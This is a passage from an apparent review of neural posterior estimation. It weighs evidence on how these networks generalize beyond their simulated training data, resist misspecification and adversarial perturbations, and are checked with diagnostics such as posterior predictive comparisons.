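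Later methods use related ideas for other purposes. Laplante and colleagues, for example, use a similar penalty in distributionally robust training. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* adjusts the trained network's input without changing the network. It replaces the observed summaries with those whose predicted data are closest to the observed data, as measured by MMD, a distance that outliers hardly affect. This addresses data that deviate from the simulations by accident. An attacker who knew about the adjustment could search for changes to the data that survive it, so a test of any defence should allow the attack to adapt.

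### The six views against the results

Standard networks can fail without warning on data unlike their simulated training data, as expected if guarantees cover only the simulated data. Cannon and colleagues found such failures with wrong simulators, Sun and colleagues with larger datasets, and Gloeckler and colleagues with small targeted changes to the data. Frazier and colleagues' moving-average experiment also supports the narrower prediction that extra simulations stop helping when the data are incompatible with the simulator. But the structured networks stayed accurate on several problems at five times the largest training size, because their designers knew how the posterior should change with size.

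Guarantees that assume a bounded shift have had little direct testing. The experiments in this section do not report density ratios, and for datasets larger than any in training the ratio is infinite. The density-ratio bound sets no limit on error in that case, so it is consistent with both the failures of the ordinary networks and the successes of the structured ones. A useful test would apply a prior shift with a known maximum ratio to a trained inference network and compare the network's error with the bound. The adversarial results show that small changes in the data can have very large effects, so bounds based on smoothness need a measured or enforced limit on how fast the posterior can change.

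Some tests have supported the main prediction of wider training. Heavy-tailed priors improved accuracy on distant tasks when training tasks were plentiful, and networks trained on simulations did better than chance on real tables. There is less support for the prediction that breadth in one respect carries over to others. Cole and colleagues found that networks trained on varied tasks still failed when the inputs changed. On the epidemic problem, the ordinary network was still at a disadvantage at five times the largest training size, even after that maximum was quadrupled.

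The evidence for the view that synthetic training makes generalization a matter of compute is mixed and indirect. Mittal and colleagues confirmed that a loss without true parameters lets researchers train on the data they care about, and that this can reduce the error. In experiments, generative flow networks showed some generalization to hidden states but were sensitive to the choice of training points. Tripling the training of ordinary networks did not close the gap in sample-size extrapolation, but this is not a fair test of the proposal because those networks used the NPE loss and were not trained on larger datasets. Nobody has yet tested the proposal's central claim at the scale Bengio and colleagues have in mind.

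In the workflow of Li and colleagues, checking each dataset caught many of the bad posteriors, and most datasets needed no MCMC. It is less clear how well these checks detect adversarial changes. Comparing simulations from the posterior with the observed data should expose many of the adversarial examples that Gloeckler and colleagues found, because the simulations did not match the data. A check that only tests whether a dataset looks unusual could miss them because the changes are so small.

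Methods that allow for a wrong model have mostly worked when their assumption about the error was right. Elsemüller and colleagues evaluated domain adaptation and found that alignment helped with unmodelled noise but could make inference fail under a wrong prior. The benchmark by Cannon and colleagues cannot show which target is best, because it used the nominal posterior as its reference. To compare targets, researchers need real data with independently measured parameters, as in the tests by O'Callaghan and colleagues on stellar spectra, and preferably several kinds of error whose causes are not supplied to the methods in advance.
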